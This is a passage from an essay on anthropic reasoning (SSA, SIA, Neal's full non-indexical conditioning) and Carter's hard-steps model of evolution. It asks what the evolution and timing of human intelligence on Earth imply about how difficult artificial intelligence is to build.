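Suppose you start with even odds between Hard Intelligence, where intelligence evolves on 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, and Non-hard Intelligence, where it evolves on most of them. Suppose also that your reference class is all evolved intelligent beings. Under either hypothesis, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so learning that we do too leaves the odds even under SSA, as in the airline questionnaire example.

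SSA still allows other facts about life on Earth to count as evidence. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours with observers. Finding it on Earth would favour the higher figure by 100 to 1. Shulman contrasts sonar with intelligence in the same way in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* An engineer can sensibly draw conclusions about how difficult sonar is from its evolution on Earth, because creatures without sonar could still have been here to notice its absence. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, so a naive engineer would be mistaken to infer that the two are about equally difficult because both evolved here.

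Under SIA, by contrast, even odds become about 10^1000 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence, because for any given number of planets with life, it implies about 10^1000 times as many observers in our position. Practically no evidence could reverse this. If everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, the odds would still be about 10^976 to 1 against it. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

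### How large the universe must be

SSA samples only from observers who actually exist, so the even odds also require a universe large enough for Hard Intelligence to produce some. To see how large, suppose that there are N planets with life, and that each has an independent chance p of producing intelligence. The probability that it evolves at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

This probability is close to 1 when Np is much larger than 1. When Np is much smaller than 1, it is roughly Np, and the existence of any observers becomes evidence against the hypothesis.

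Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, estimates that the observable universe has roughly 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each. If every star has one planet with life, there are 10^22 such planets. If the chance p of a civilisation arising on each were 1 in 10^15, about ten million would arise, and our existence would not count against the hypothesis that intelligence is that unlikely to evolve. If p were 1 in 10^30, the chance of even one civilisation arising would be 1 in 100 million.

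So if the universe is no larger than the part we can observe, under SSA our existence counts against any hypothesis on which intelligence evolves on fewer than about 1 planet in 10^22. A chance of 1 in 10^20 is above that threshold and would still be enough to discourage engineers. *Computation complexity of AGI design* assumes an infinite universe, but a milder version of its argument could work without one.

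The extreme version requires around 10^1000 planets, which counts against it only to the extent that such a universe is improbable. Suppose you give a universe of that size a 20% chance, independently of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Observers would then exist in only that 20% of cases if Hard Intelligence is true, but in all cases if Non-hard Intelligence is true. If you started with even odds, they would become 5 to 1 against Hard Intelligence, a probability of 1/6. If you gave such a universe an 80% chance instead, the probability of Hard Intelligence would be 4/9.

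Neither shift comes close to refuting it. Cosmologists also have reasons unrelated to intelligence for taking an infinite universe seriously. Neal noted in 2006 that most theories of cosmic inflation, an early period of very rapid expansion, imply that the universe is infinite. The case for a vast universe would be weaker if it had been proposed only to explain human luck.

A vast universe also makes it harder to dismiss rules like SSA and SIA as idle speculation. If the universe is big enough, someone somewhere has run a careful experiment and got a wildly misleading result. You can then learn almost nothing about the world from the fact that somebody made a particular observation. To learn from an experiment, you need a reason to think your own result isn't one of the misleading ones. SSA gives you one by treating you as a random member of a group whose observations are mostly accurate.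 Anyone who argues that lucky evolution is unsurprising in a vast universe needs some rule of this kind.

### Why SIA does not make intelligence very easy to evolve

SIA favours hypotheses with more observers who see what we see, and we see that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually appeared early, more planets would have civilisations, but fewer would have one that arrived so late. SIA therefore does not imply that intelligence evolves almost at once wherever there is life.

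We also see no sign of anyone else. If civilisations were common, one might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or made itself visible to us. Neal describes this trade-off with a simple model. Let p be the chance that evolution produces you, with all your memories, if no other species interferes. Other species become more common in proportion to p. Let V stand for the opportunities they have had to reach us, and f for how readily they travel, settle or send signals. The expected number of species that interfere is then fpV, and the chance that you exist and know of no aliens is

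p × e^(−fpV).

The chance of your existing under an empty sky is largest when fpV = 1, meaning that on average one other civilisation would have reached us. That chance is about 800 times smaller if p is ten times higher than the value that gives fpV = 1, but only about four times smaller if p is ten times lower. An intermediate level of difficulty therefore fits best. Values of p far below the best one, such as 1 in 10^1000, still fit very badly, because the chance then shrinks in direct proportion to p.

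SIA also affects how we should explain the absence of visible alien civilisations. Intelligence may be rare, or civilisations may be common but never become visible, because interstellar travel is impossible or because they nearly always destroy themselves first. Suppose you give the second explanation a probability of only 0.1%, but it implies a million times as many observers like us. Under SIA, you should then favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the absence of visible civilisations gives someone who accepts SIA little reason to think that intelligence rarely evolves.

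The argument so far assumes that the sky is as empty as it looks. According to the simulation argument, advanced civilisations might run enormous numbers of simulations containing conscious people, some with experiences just like ours. SIA multiplies even a small probability of this by the huge number of simulated observers, which makes it nearly certain that we are among them. The number of observers like us would then depend mainly on how much of the universe's computing material civilisations use. Intelligence would have to evolve often enough for them to claim most of it, but evolving more often would add few observers. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as Hard Intelligence implies.

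Advanced AI would also make simulations on that scale easier to run. This gives someone who accepts SIA a further reason, independent of how humans evolved, to expect that AI can be built.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. In Neal's version, one implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, and the other implies about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment seems to refute that theory, the philosopher will blame error or fraud, because either is far more likely than one in a trillion. This seems an unreasonable way to settle a question in physics.

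Neal replies that the story combines two cases. The theories might disagree about how large the universe is, or they might agree on its size but disagree about how densely observers are spread through it. He defends the philosopher only in the second case, which is how Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ.

His example is the astronomer Marochnik's theory that planets like Earth can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose the region contains a tenth of the galaxy's stars, and the rival theory allows such planets everywhere. If you start with even odds and don't know where the Sun is, SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because it implies a tenth as many observers. If you then learn that the Sun is inside the region, the odds return to even. Under SSA, the odds stay even until you learn where the Sun is, and then become 10 to 1 in favour of his theory.

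To decide between these answers, Neal imagines a dozen intelligent plasma beings living in the atmosphere of every star, whose existence doesn't depend on planets. When the Sun's inhabitants discover life on Earth, they will count it as 10 to 1 evidence against Marochnik's theory, because such planets are rare if his theory is true. When they learn that the Sun is in the favoured region, they will return to even odds. Similarly, finding a certain fish in an acidic lake doesn't tell you whether it lives only in acidic lakes. The plasma beings reason in an ordinary scientific way and reach the same conclusions as a human who accepts SIA.

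The same device applies to evolution. An onlooker living in the Sun who finds intelligent life on Earth has excellent evidence against Hard Intelligence, because that hypothesis makes the discovery 10^1000 times less likely. If humans and the onlooker began with the same beliefs and then shared everything they knew, it would be strange for them to disagree, but they will if humans use SSA with evolved beings as their reference class. Humans can restore agreement by widening the class to include the onlookers. Their beliefs about planets then depend on how many beings live in stars, though, which looks irrelevant.

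Neal admits that unease remains when the numbers are extreme. Suppose you calculate that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets if Newton's theory of gravity is accurate enough, and a billion if you need Einstein's, and you think the two results are equally likely. Under SIA, you should then favour a billion by a million to one before you have checked your arithmetic.

He argues that our seeing no other civilizations limits how common observers can be, and that many different factors could bring their number up to that limit, so no single factor has to be large. For example, he gives one factor, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, an average value of 0.111 on ordinary evidence. Taking our existence into account would raise that average to 0.137 if other species could never interfere with us, but it stays at 0.111 if there is a substantial chance of interference.

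We may therefore learn little from SIA about whether a particular evolutionary step had a 1% or a 10% chance of happening. But SIA still counts overwhelmingly against a step with a chance of 1 in 10^1000, because the other chances cannot exceed 1 and so cannot make up for one that small.

### Infinitely many observers

SIA has more trouble with theories that disagree about the size of the universe. Neal finds no onlookers who would support the philosopher in this case, and he thinks we can't soundly judge how probable such theories are to begin with. The problem is worst for infinite universes. If you give any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, SIA requires you to become certain of it. In the LessWrong discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, one commenter took this as a warning against careless use of infinity rather than a defect in SIA.

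But someone who accepts SIA can't easily ignore the possibility of an infinite universe, because SIA favors hypotheses with more observers. In an infinite universe, both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence imply infinitely many observers, and dividing one infinity by another gives no definite odds. To recover the factor of 10^1000, you have to use another measure, such as the number of observers in an equal volume of space. This seems a natural choice, but it is an assumption that isn't part of SIA.

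### The choice of reference class

SSA avoids that kind of certainty, but its results depend on who belongs to the reference class. In God's Coin Toss, suppose the class contains only people who have learned that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone in the class is then in your position whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 100/101.

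The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. Suppose every animal with a nervous system counts as an observer, and such animals are common on planets with life. If intelligence evolves on most of those planets, perhaps one observer in a billion has human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, the proportion is about 10^1000 times smaller. SSA then favours Non-hard Intelligence as strongly as SIA does, because you would be that much less likely to find yourself with human-level intelligence if Hard Intelligence were true. The claim that our existence is no evidence therefore depends on leaving other animals out of the class. That may be reasonable, since they can't consider the question, but SSA itself doesn't require it.

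Neal regards this dependence as a fatal weakness, because choosing a reference class expresses no belief about the world. Bostrom has compared this choice to choosing prior probabilities, about which reasonable people may differ. Neal answers that a prior at least expresses an opinion about the facts.

SSA can also be presumptuous. The Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as people. If bacteria were intelligent, a random intelligent being would almost certainly be a bacterium, so under SSA the fact that you are human is overwhelming evidence that bacteria are not intelligent. The Doomsday Argument has the same form. About 60 billion humans were born before you, and you are 1,000 times more likely to have that position if there will be 200 billion humans in total than if there will be 200 trillion. SSA therefore shifts the odds towards early extinction by a factor of 1,000, without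 any evidence about wars or asteroids. Some philosophers accept this result, but Neal thinks it is absurd.

SIA doesn't have this problem as long as the class includes everyone who might share your observations. If a hypothesis implies C members of the class, D of whom observe what you observe, SIA multiplies its probability by C and SSA then multiplies it by D/C. The product is D, so the size of the class makes no difference.

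### Conditioning on all the evidence

Neal would abandon both rules. In his alternative, *full non-indexical conditioning*, you ask how probable each hypothesis makes the existence of someone with exactly your memories. You don't need a reference class or the assumption that you are a random sample of anything.

For evolution, the result usually agrees with SIA. Suppose that each civilisation has some minute chance of producing a person with your memories. Non-hard Intelligence implies 10^1000 times as many civilisations, so such a person is about 10^1000 times more probable. This remains true even if the universe is large enough for Hard Intelligence to produce observers. With 10^2000 planets, Hard Intelligence would produce about 10^1000 civilisations, so it would be unsurprising that observers exist, but someone with your particular memories would still be far less likely to exist than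 under Non-hard Intelligence.

The agreement ends when the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of you. Neal estimates that if each of your 100 billion neurons stores just one bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. In an infinite universe that varies enough, someone with your memories is certain to exist under either hypothesis, so conditioning on that person's existence does not change the odds.

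Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now, because he doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one could matter to questions about our own neighbourhood. But the difference matters a great deal for Hard Intelligence, the claim that evolution was extremely lucky. Neal's method rejects the claim if the universe is vast but finite, and provides no argument against it if the universe is infinite, as Squark assumes.

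The forum post *Anthropics* also objects that duplicates can make the method inconsistent over time, because the probability you expect to have later can differ from the one you have now. Suppose there is either one copy of you or ten, with equal probability, and each copy is about to see a random six-digit number. The odds are even at first, because someone with your present memories exists in both cases. Once you see your number, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of ten copies, because ten draws are about ten times as likely as one to produce that number. But you knew before looking that any number would shift the odds this way.

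A more modest proposal is to do without named principles and model how planets come to have inhabitants who ask this question. A researcher would write down several models of evolution, imagine drawing a planet at random from those whose inhabitants have discovered that they evolved, and estimate how likely a planet like Earth would be under each model. Shulman suggests something close to this when he treats the Earth as a random sample from planets with civilisations. On this approach, the existence of human intelligence is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every planet in the draw has intelligent inhabitants, but when it appeared and what other animals can do may be evidence.

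This makes the problem easier to study but doesn't remove the choice that troubled Neal. If the researcher instead drew from all planets with life, the presence of humans would be very strong evidence for Non-hard Intelligence.

### Choosing actions instead of probabilities

Another way to test the rules is to ask how people should bet. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who agrees to be put to sleep while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes once. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, and the second time she has no memory of the first. Each time she wakes, she has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Reasoning like SIA's gives 1/3, because one of the three possible awakenings follows heads, while reasoning like SSA's gives 1/2.

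Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She buys one ticket after heads and two after tails, so on average she breaks even at a price of about 67p. This seems to support 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, and *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) notes that betting arguments generally favour 1/3. It adds that some philosophers think people who answer 1/2 can resist these arguments, particularly if they accept *evidential decision theory*, on which you judge an action by what you would expect to happen given that you take it. Beauty can give tails a probability of 1/2 and still reason that, if it was tails, buying now means buying twice. She will then pay the same 67p, so we can't tell from her betting which belief she holds.

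In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) therefore tries to find the right decision without calculating anthropic probabilities. His theory assumes that other people in your position will make the same choice as you, so what you should do depends on whose gains you care about. It is a special case of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Squark hoped to use updateless decision theory to rework the argument in *Computation complexity of AGI design*.

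In one thought experiment, every civilisation must decide whether to pay for an AI project that will succeed only if intelligence is not hard to evolve, and the two hypotheses have equal prior odds. If the project can work, 10^1000 times as many civilisations will gain as will lose if it can't. Anyone who cares about the total welfare of all civilisations should therefore act almost as if Non-hard Intelligence were certain. Shulman lists this sort of collective betting as one motive for accepting SIA.

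If you care only about yourself, the gains on other planets don't matter to you. *Anthropic decision theory VI* applies the theory to the Presumptuous Philosopher and concludes that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, as under SSA. This conclusion depends on how you identify yourself across possible universes, since most people in the larger universe have no counterpart in the smaller one.

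This may be a good guide to action, and Armstrong presents it as a practical method rather than the ideal theory of decision. But it doesn't answer the factual question of how likely the project is to succeed. Two people with the same evidence could choose differently because they have different values.

Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* also tries to avoid most anthropic reasoning. It recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once and using the ordinary prior probability of each hypothesis. If the universe is large enough to contain copies of you under both hypotheses, your existence gives you no reason to prefer either.

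### The verdict on the evolutionary argument

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the idea that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while the support under SSA is mixed and perhaps moderate. The support under SSA comes from the timing of evolution and from intelligence in other animals, not from human existence. They think the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely.

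That seems fair, but how much SIA's strong support should count depends on how likely SIA is to be the right rule. Suppose you give SIA a 30% chance of being right and SSA, with evolved beings as the reference class, a 70% chance. One simple approach is to average their answers, weighted by those chances. Starting from even odds, SIA makes Non-hard Intelligence nearly certain and SSA leaves it at 50%, so the average is about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. This is far below the near-certainty SIA gives on its own, but it still shifts the odds in favour of the evolutionary argument.

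Squark's claim that evolution was extremely lucky is harder to defend, because it requires SIA to be wrong and the universe to be large enough for such luck to occur somewhere. Even then, SSA only prevents human existence from counting against the claim.

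## What does the timing of evolution on Earth show?

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but it need not have taken four billion years, so the date can count as evidence even under SSA. Shulman imagines that humans had appeared in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period. Such an early arrival would be highly likely if intelligence evolves very easily and very unlikely if it is hard to evolve, so those humans would have had good reason to trust the evolutionary argument. Humans actually appeared about four-fifths of the way through, and Shulman concludes that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, though it could still be anything from moderately to astronomically hard.

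### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that two apparently unrelated periods are surprisingly similar in length. Humans appeared roughly 5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will burn steadily for roughly 10 billion years in all. The first period depends on mutation and natural selection and the second on nuclear reactions, so they could easily have differed by many powers of ten.

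In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) retrace Carter's argument. He compared the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours if it stayed habitable forever (t̄) with the time it actually stays habitable (T). If t̄ were much shorter than T, most observers would live on young planets. Carter rejected this possibility because he couldn't think of anything that would have delayed our arrival by billions of years. He also thought it implausible that t̄ and T would happen to be about equal. That left the possibility that t̄ is much longer than T. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before observers appeared. On the few exceptions, observers would usually take a large part of the available time to appear, as humans did.

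This reasoning starts from a very broad range of guesses about t̄, which makes a value near T look like a coincidence. It also assumes that nothing on the young Earth hindered human evolution, an assumption geologists dispute.

### The hard-step model

Carter supposed that evolution had to complete several steps in order, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells. A *hard step* is one that, after the earlier steps are complete, takes longer on average than the planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". Easy steps take so little time that they can be left out of the model.

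Suppose there are n hard steps with expected waiting times a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, all much longer than T. Once step i becomes possible, it has a chance of about dx/aᵢ of happening in any short interval dx. This chance hardly changes over the planet's lifetime, because even the whole lifetime is too short to make the step likely. The probability that the steps happen at particular times x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ is then about

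(dx₁/a₁) × (dx₂/a₂) × … × (dxₙ/aₙ).

The times themselves don't appear in this product, so every ordered set of times within T is about equally likely. There are n! ways to order n times, and only one has the steps in the right sequence. Adding up all the possibilities gives

P(success within T) ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

Carter's formula lacked the n! because he treated the steps as independent. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that each step can happen only after the one before, which makes success less likely than he calculated. The correction doesn't affect the timing, since it reduces the chance of success by the same factor whatever T is.

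The formula implies that doubling the habitable period multiplies the chance of success by 2ⁿ. On planets that succeed, all ordered sets of times are equally likely, so the steps are distributed like n points placed at random in that period. The points divide it into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1), and the last gap is the habitable time left over. The average gap doesn't depend on the waiting times a₁ to aₙ, so a step that would typically take a trillion years leaves the same average gap as one that would typically take a trillion trillion.

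The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to open five locks in a row by random guessing. The locks have from one to five dials, and would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only from those who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the locks took about 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. These times suggest which two locks were easiest, but the other three took about equally long, although one was a hundred times harder than another. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 12 to 18 minutes on average in the successful runs.

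*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that researchers introduced this model in 1953 to describe cancer. If a tumour needs six rare mutations, for example, the risk of having developed a tumour by a given age rises roughly as the sixth power of that age. Researchers have confirmed power laws of this kind and sometimes use them to infer the number of mutations. But they can study many patients, and we know of only one planet with intelligent life.

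### How many hard steps could there have been?

If a planet completes n hard steps within a time T, the chance that it finishes by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ, because all n randomly timed steps must fall before t. The Earth's oceans formed up to 4.4 billion years ago. If the Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years, the chance of finishing seven hard steps as early as we did is (4.4/5.5)⁷, or about 21%. Seven steps are possible, but a much larger number would make it unlikely that we finished with this much time left.

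Carter assumed that life could continue until the Sun leaves its stable phase, about 5 billion years from now. Later models suggest that, long before then, the brightening Sun will overheat the planet or reduce carbon dioxide until plants starve. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, give complex life another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. Mills and colleagues, citing models published between 1992 and 2024, give the biosphere, or at least most land plants, 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. The table shows how much these different estimates change the answer.

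| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing this early with 1.1 billion years left | With 1.9 billion years left | With 5 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 47% |
| 2 | 64% | 49% | 22% |
| 4 | 41% | 24% | 5% |
| 7 | 21% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 7% | 1% | 0.01% |

Setting the average gap, T/(n + 1), equal to the time left over gives a rough best fit for the number of steps, n. The result is four steps if 1.1 billion years are left, and only two or three if 1.9 billion are left. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect published estimates that include a best fit of four, Carter's revised figure of five or six, and an upper limit of twelve.

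A fixed delay tightens the limit. If a process that always takes 2 billion years had to finish first, seven hard steps would have had to fit into the remaining 2.4 billion years, and the 21% would drop to (2.4/3.5)⁷, or about 7%.

Shulman and Bostrom use these limits to reject the idea that luck sped up human evolution at hundreds or thousands of points across the last few billion years. But the limits apply to the number of hard steps, not to how hard each one was. If there was just one, it was equally likely to happen at any time in the habitable period, so the arrival of human intelligence four-fifths of the way through is unremarkable. This is true whether the step's chance of happening at all was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10^1000. Timing is therefore only weak evidence against Squark's version of the claim, which needs just one enormous piece of luck.

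It is also unclear whether the known steps fit the model especially well. Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates from earlier work: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Random points are seldom so evenly spaced, although writers often present this regularity as a success for the model. Five random points would divide 5.5 billion years into six gaps, with the longest averaging about 2.2 billion years and the shortest about 150 million. The model predicts that the gaps have equal average lengths across many planets, not that they are equal on any one planet. Some researchers also choose candidates partly for their even spacing, which may explain some of the regularity.

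### How hard were they?

Carter assumed the steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead start with a list of steps and ask how long each would typically take. In their main examples, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago and human intelligence roughly now. They have Earth remaining habitable for another billion years.

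For each combination of expected waiting times, they calculate how probable these dates are, then correct for the selection effect by dividing by the probability that all the steps would finish before the Earth became uninhabitable. Without this correction, the dates would make it almost certain that all the steps typically finish within 100 billion years. The corrected dates are still strong evidence against short expected times, since a step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected time of only 100 million. But they can't rule out long expected times, because the corrected likelihood levels off at n!/Tⁿ, the value for n random points in order, as the expected times grow.

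They also need initial probabilities. They give equal weight to every power of ten between 10^−14 billion years, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide, and 10^10 billion years. Without the dates, a model with three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence) gives a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Including the dates reduces this to 0.2% and gives a 70% probability that the chance is below 1 in 10^24, low enough that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

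Much of this pessimism comes from the initial probabilities. The dates rule out fast steps, but they fit a waiting time of a trillion years as well as one of a billion billion. If the longest waiting time allowed for each step were 40 billion years, the three-step model would give a 10% probability that intelligence has more than a 10% chance of evolving on a planet like ours. With a maximum of about 6 billion years, that probability would rise to 50%.

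Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard such low limits as unreasonable, because some steps might have required a precise combination of rare events. Their analogy is a protein with 300 units, which has more than 10^285 possible shapes and would never find the right one by random search. Real proteins usually fold within seconds because natural selection has favoured sequences that fold reliably, but natural selection didn't exist before life began. They suggest that language may likewise have needed a particular set of genetic variants that brought no benefit separately. These arguments are a reason to take long waiting times seriously, but they don't show that any step was a blind search. Other researchers think that language evolved gradually under selection, as the eye did.

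Even if the result is right, the luck may have been in earlier steps rather than in the evolution of intelligence. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include only the origins of life and of complex cells, they still find only a 4% probability that a planet has more than a 1% chance of completing both.

The early origin of life doesn't show whether that step was easy. Mills and colleagues report that the Earth became habitable between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago, and that the earliest claimed chemical traces of life in sedimentary rocks are about 3.7 billion years old. Life therefore took at most 200 to 800 million years to appear. Among planets that complete five hard steps within 5.5 billion years, about 17% would complete the first within 200 million years, and about 54% within 800 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that life would have had to appear within about 5 million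 years for its timing alone to show that its origin is not extremely rare. A second, independent origin of life would be better evidence, because only one origin is needed for observers to exist.

Their conclusion also depends on SSA-style reasoning. Under SIA, very slow steps are almost impossible to believe in, for the same reasons as Hard Intelligence.

In the hard-steps model, the chance of evolving intelligence grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time available and n is the number of hard steps, so long-lived planets should produce most observers. Red dwarfs make up about three-quarters of ordinary stars and typically last a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as the Earth, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that they would be between 10^4 and 10^10 times more likely to produce intelligence, depending on the number of steps. It would then be strange that we orbit the Sun. They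 infer that something makes red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable, such as violent flares or having one side of the planet always face the star. If astronomers found that these planets suit complex life, that would be strong evidence against the model.

### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter knew of nothing that would have delayed the evolution of intelligence on Earth, so he rejected the possibility that it evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues think there was an obvious cause of delay, because the early Earth had no air that a human could breathe. Oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere only 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when about half the Earth's history had passed, and reached roughly its present level 420 to 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently. The Earth has therefore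 been suitable for humans for only about the last 9% of its history.

Some researchers propose that each major transition had to wait for conditions on the planet to change, and then happened fairly readily. The evidence that low oxygen caused a delay is clearest for humans. Complex cells needed far less oxygen than humans do, between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's level, and may have appeared long after that much was available. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage delayed the first animals, because nobody knows how much oxygen they needed. Neither the origin of life nor photosynthesis required oxygen, but life needed liquid oceans and an end to sterilising meteorite impacts, and photosynthesis may have needed cooler seas or more land.

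This account also has to explain why the transitions seem to have happened only once, which is the main biological reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the evidence of other cases may have disappeared. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria in much the same way about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plant. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

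An evolutionary transition could also be likely and still happen only once, if the first success prevents others. A species that already fills a niche can outcompete newcomers before they have time to improve. Or the first success may destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise, as life did when it filled the air with oxygen and ended the chemistry from which it had probably begun.

Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-step model, not a refutation of it. Their strongest point is that Carter was too quick to dismiss any delay. Their account explains his coincidence less convincingly, because it leaves open why oxygen took billions of years to build up rather than a hundred million or a hundred billion. They suggest that oxygen may have been bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but concede that they don't know whether the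 Earth was typical. If most planets never accumulate enough oxygen, or do so too late, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. These assumptions made fast steps much more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving. Late oxygen could therefore still explain the dates, but it doesn't rule out hard steps. Because short waits are also compatible with extremely hard steps, the answer again depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

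Telescopes may help decide between the two accounts. Astronomers should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many older Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right, but on few if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step. Neither finding would reveal much about how likely brains are to evolve, since oxygen can build up on a planet with no life more complex than bacteria.

### From ape to human

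For AI, the most important hard step would be one that produced the algorithms of human intelligence. Carter's original candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and what he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", which presumably came after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step probably occurred in the roughly 6 million years since that split. If there were seven hard steps and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other six also fell within the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8%.

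The change from ape to human could still have been a hard step, even though 6 million years is tiny compared with the billion or so still to come. The time since two lineages separated isn't necessarily how long the step took to occur. In the lock example, the time for each lock is counted from when the previous one opens. For a hard step in the brain, it is counted from when everything else the step requires is in place. If the step could have happened in any early primate, that time began tens of millions of years before the human lineage separated.

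Suppose the clock started s years ago and the Earth has R habitable years left. A single hard step is equally likely to happen at any time in that period, so the chance that it happens within the first s years is

s / (s + R).

The table shows that the result depends heavily on the starting point. For the first primates, the table uses the middle of Shulman's range of 55 to 85 million years. The 600 million years in the second column is how long Squark expects trees to survive.

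| When the clock starts | 600 million years left | 1.1 billion years left | 1.9 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees, 6 million years ago | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| First primates, about 70 million years ago | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Hands, 100 million years ago (Squark's date) | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| Oxygen near today's level, 400 million years ago | 40% | 27% | 17% |

If the step to human intelligence needed something that only recent apes had, its quick arrival would be strong evidence that the step was easy, but the timing would be very weak evidence if the step needed only oxygen and a nervous system.

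*Computation complexity of AGI design* contains a model meant to make a late hard step plausible, based on Squark's division of the mind into an easy component, E, and a hard component, H. In the model, an early form of E first works with a crude substitute for H, perhaps a rule of thumb useful in a narrow range of situations. H then appears by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor and replaces the substitute. This makes improvements to E much more beneficial, so selection quickly produces modern humans. The few million years of rapid change therefore come after the hard step and are weak evidence of how long it took to occur.

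Squark says this model would be less plausible if our ancestors had acquired another property needed for intelligence shortly before H, because a hard step should usually take evolution much longer. The best candidate Squark can think of is hands, which the post says evolved about 100 million years ago. With 600 million years left, the chance of H arriving so soon after hands is 100/700, or 1 in 7, which Squark considers too high to rule out the model.

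That is fair, but the timing is still evidence against H, though far from a refutation. If an easy step would almost certainly have happened within 100 million years, the timing favours an easy step by about 7 to 1, which would reduce an initial 50% probability that the step was hard to about 12%. Newer habitability estimates strengthen this evidence by reducing the chance that a hard step would happen this soon to between 5% and 9%. These figures assume that hands were the last requirement. If H was useful only to an ape that already walked upright and had its hands free, the relevant period began a few million years ago and the chance is about 1% or less. Squark offers no independent way to tell what H required, and admits to being unsure where in our ancestry the hard step occurred.

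### Extinctions and dead ends

Extinction events happen every 100 million years or so, and Squark argues in further defence that we therefore can't expect a much longer gap between hands and H. An extinction could wipe out every animal with hands, and evolution would then have to produce hands again before H was of any use. On this argument, H can only appear in the intervals between extinctions.

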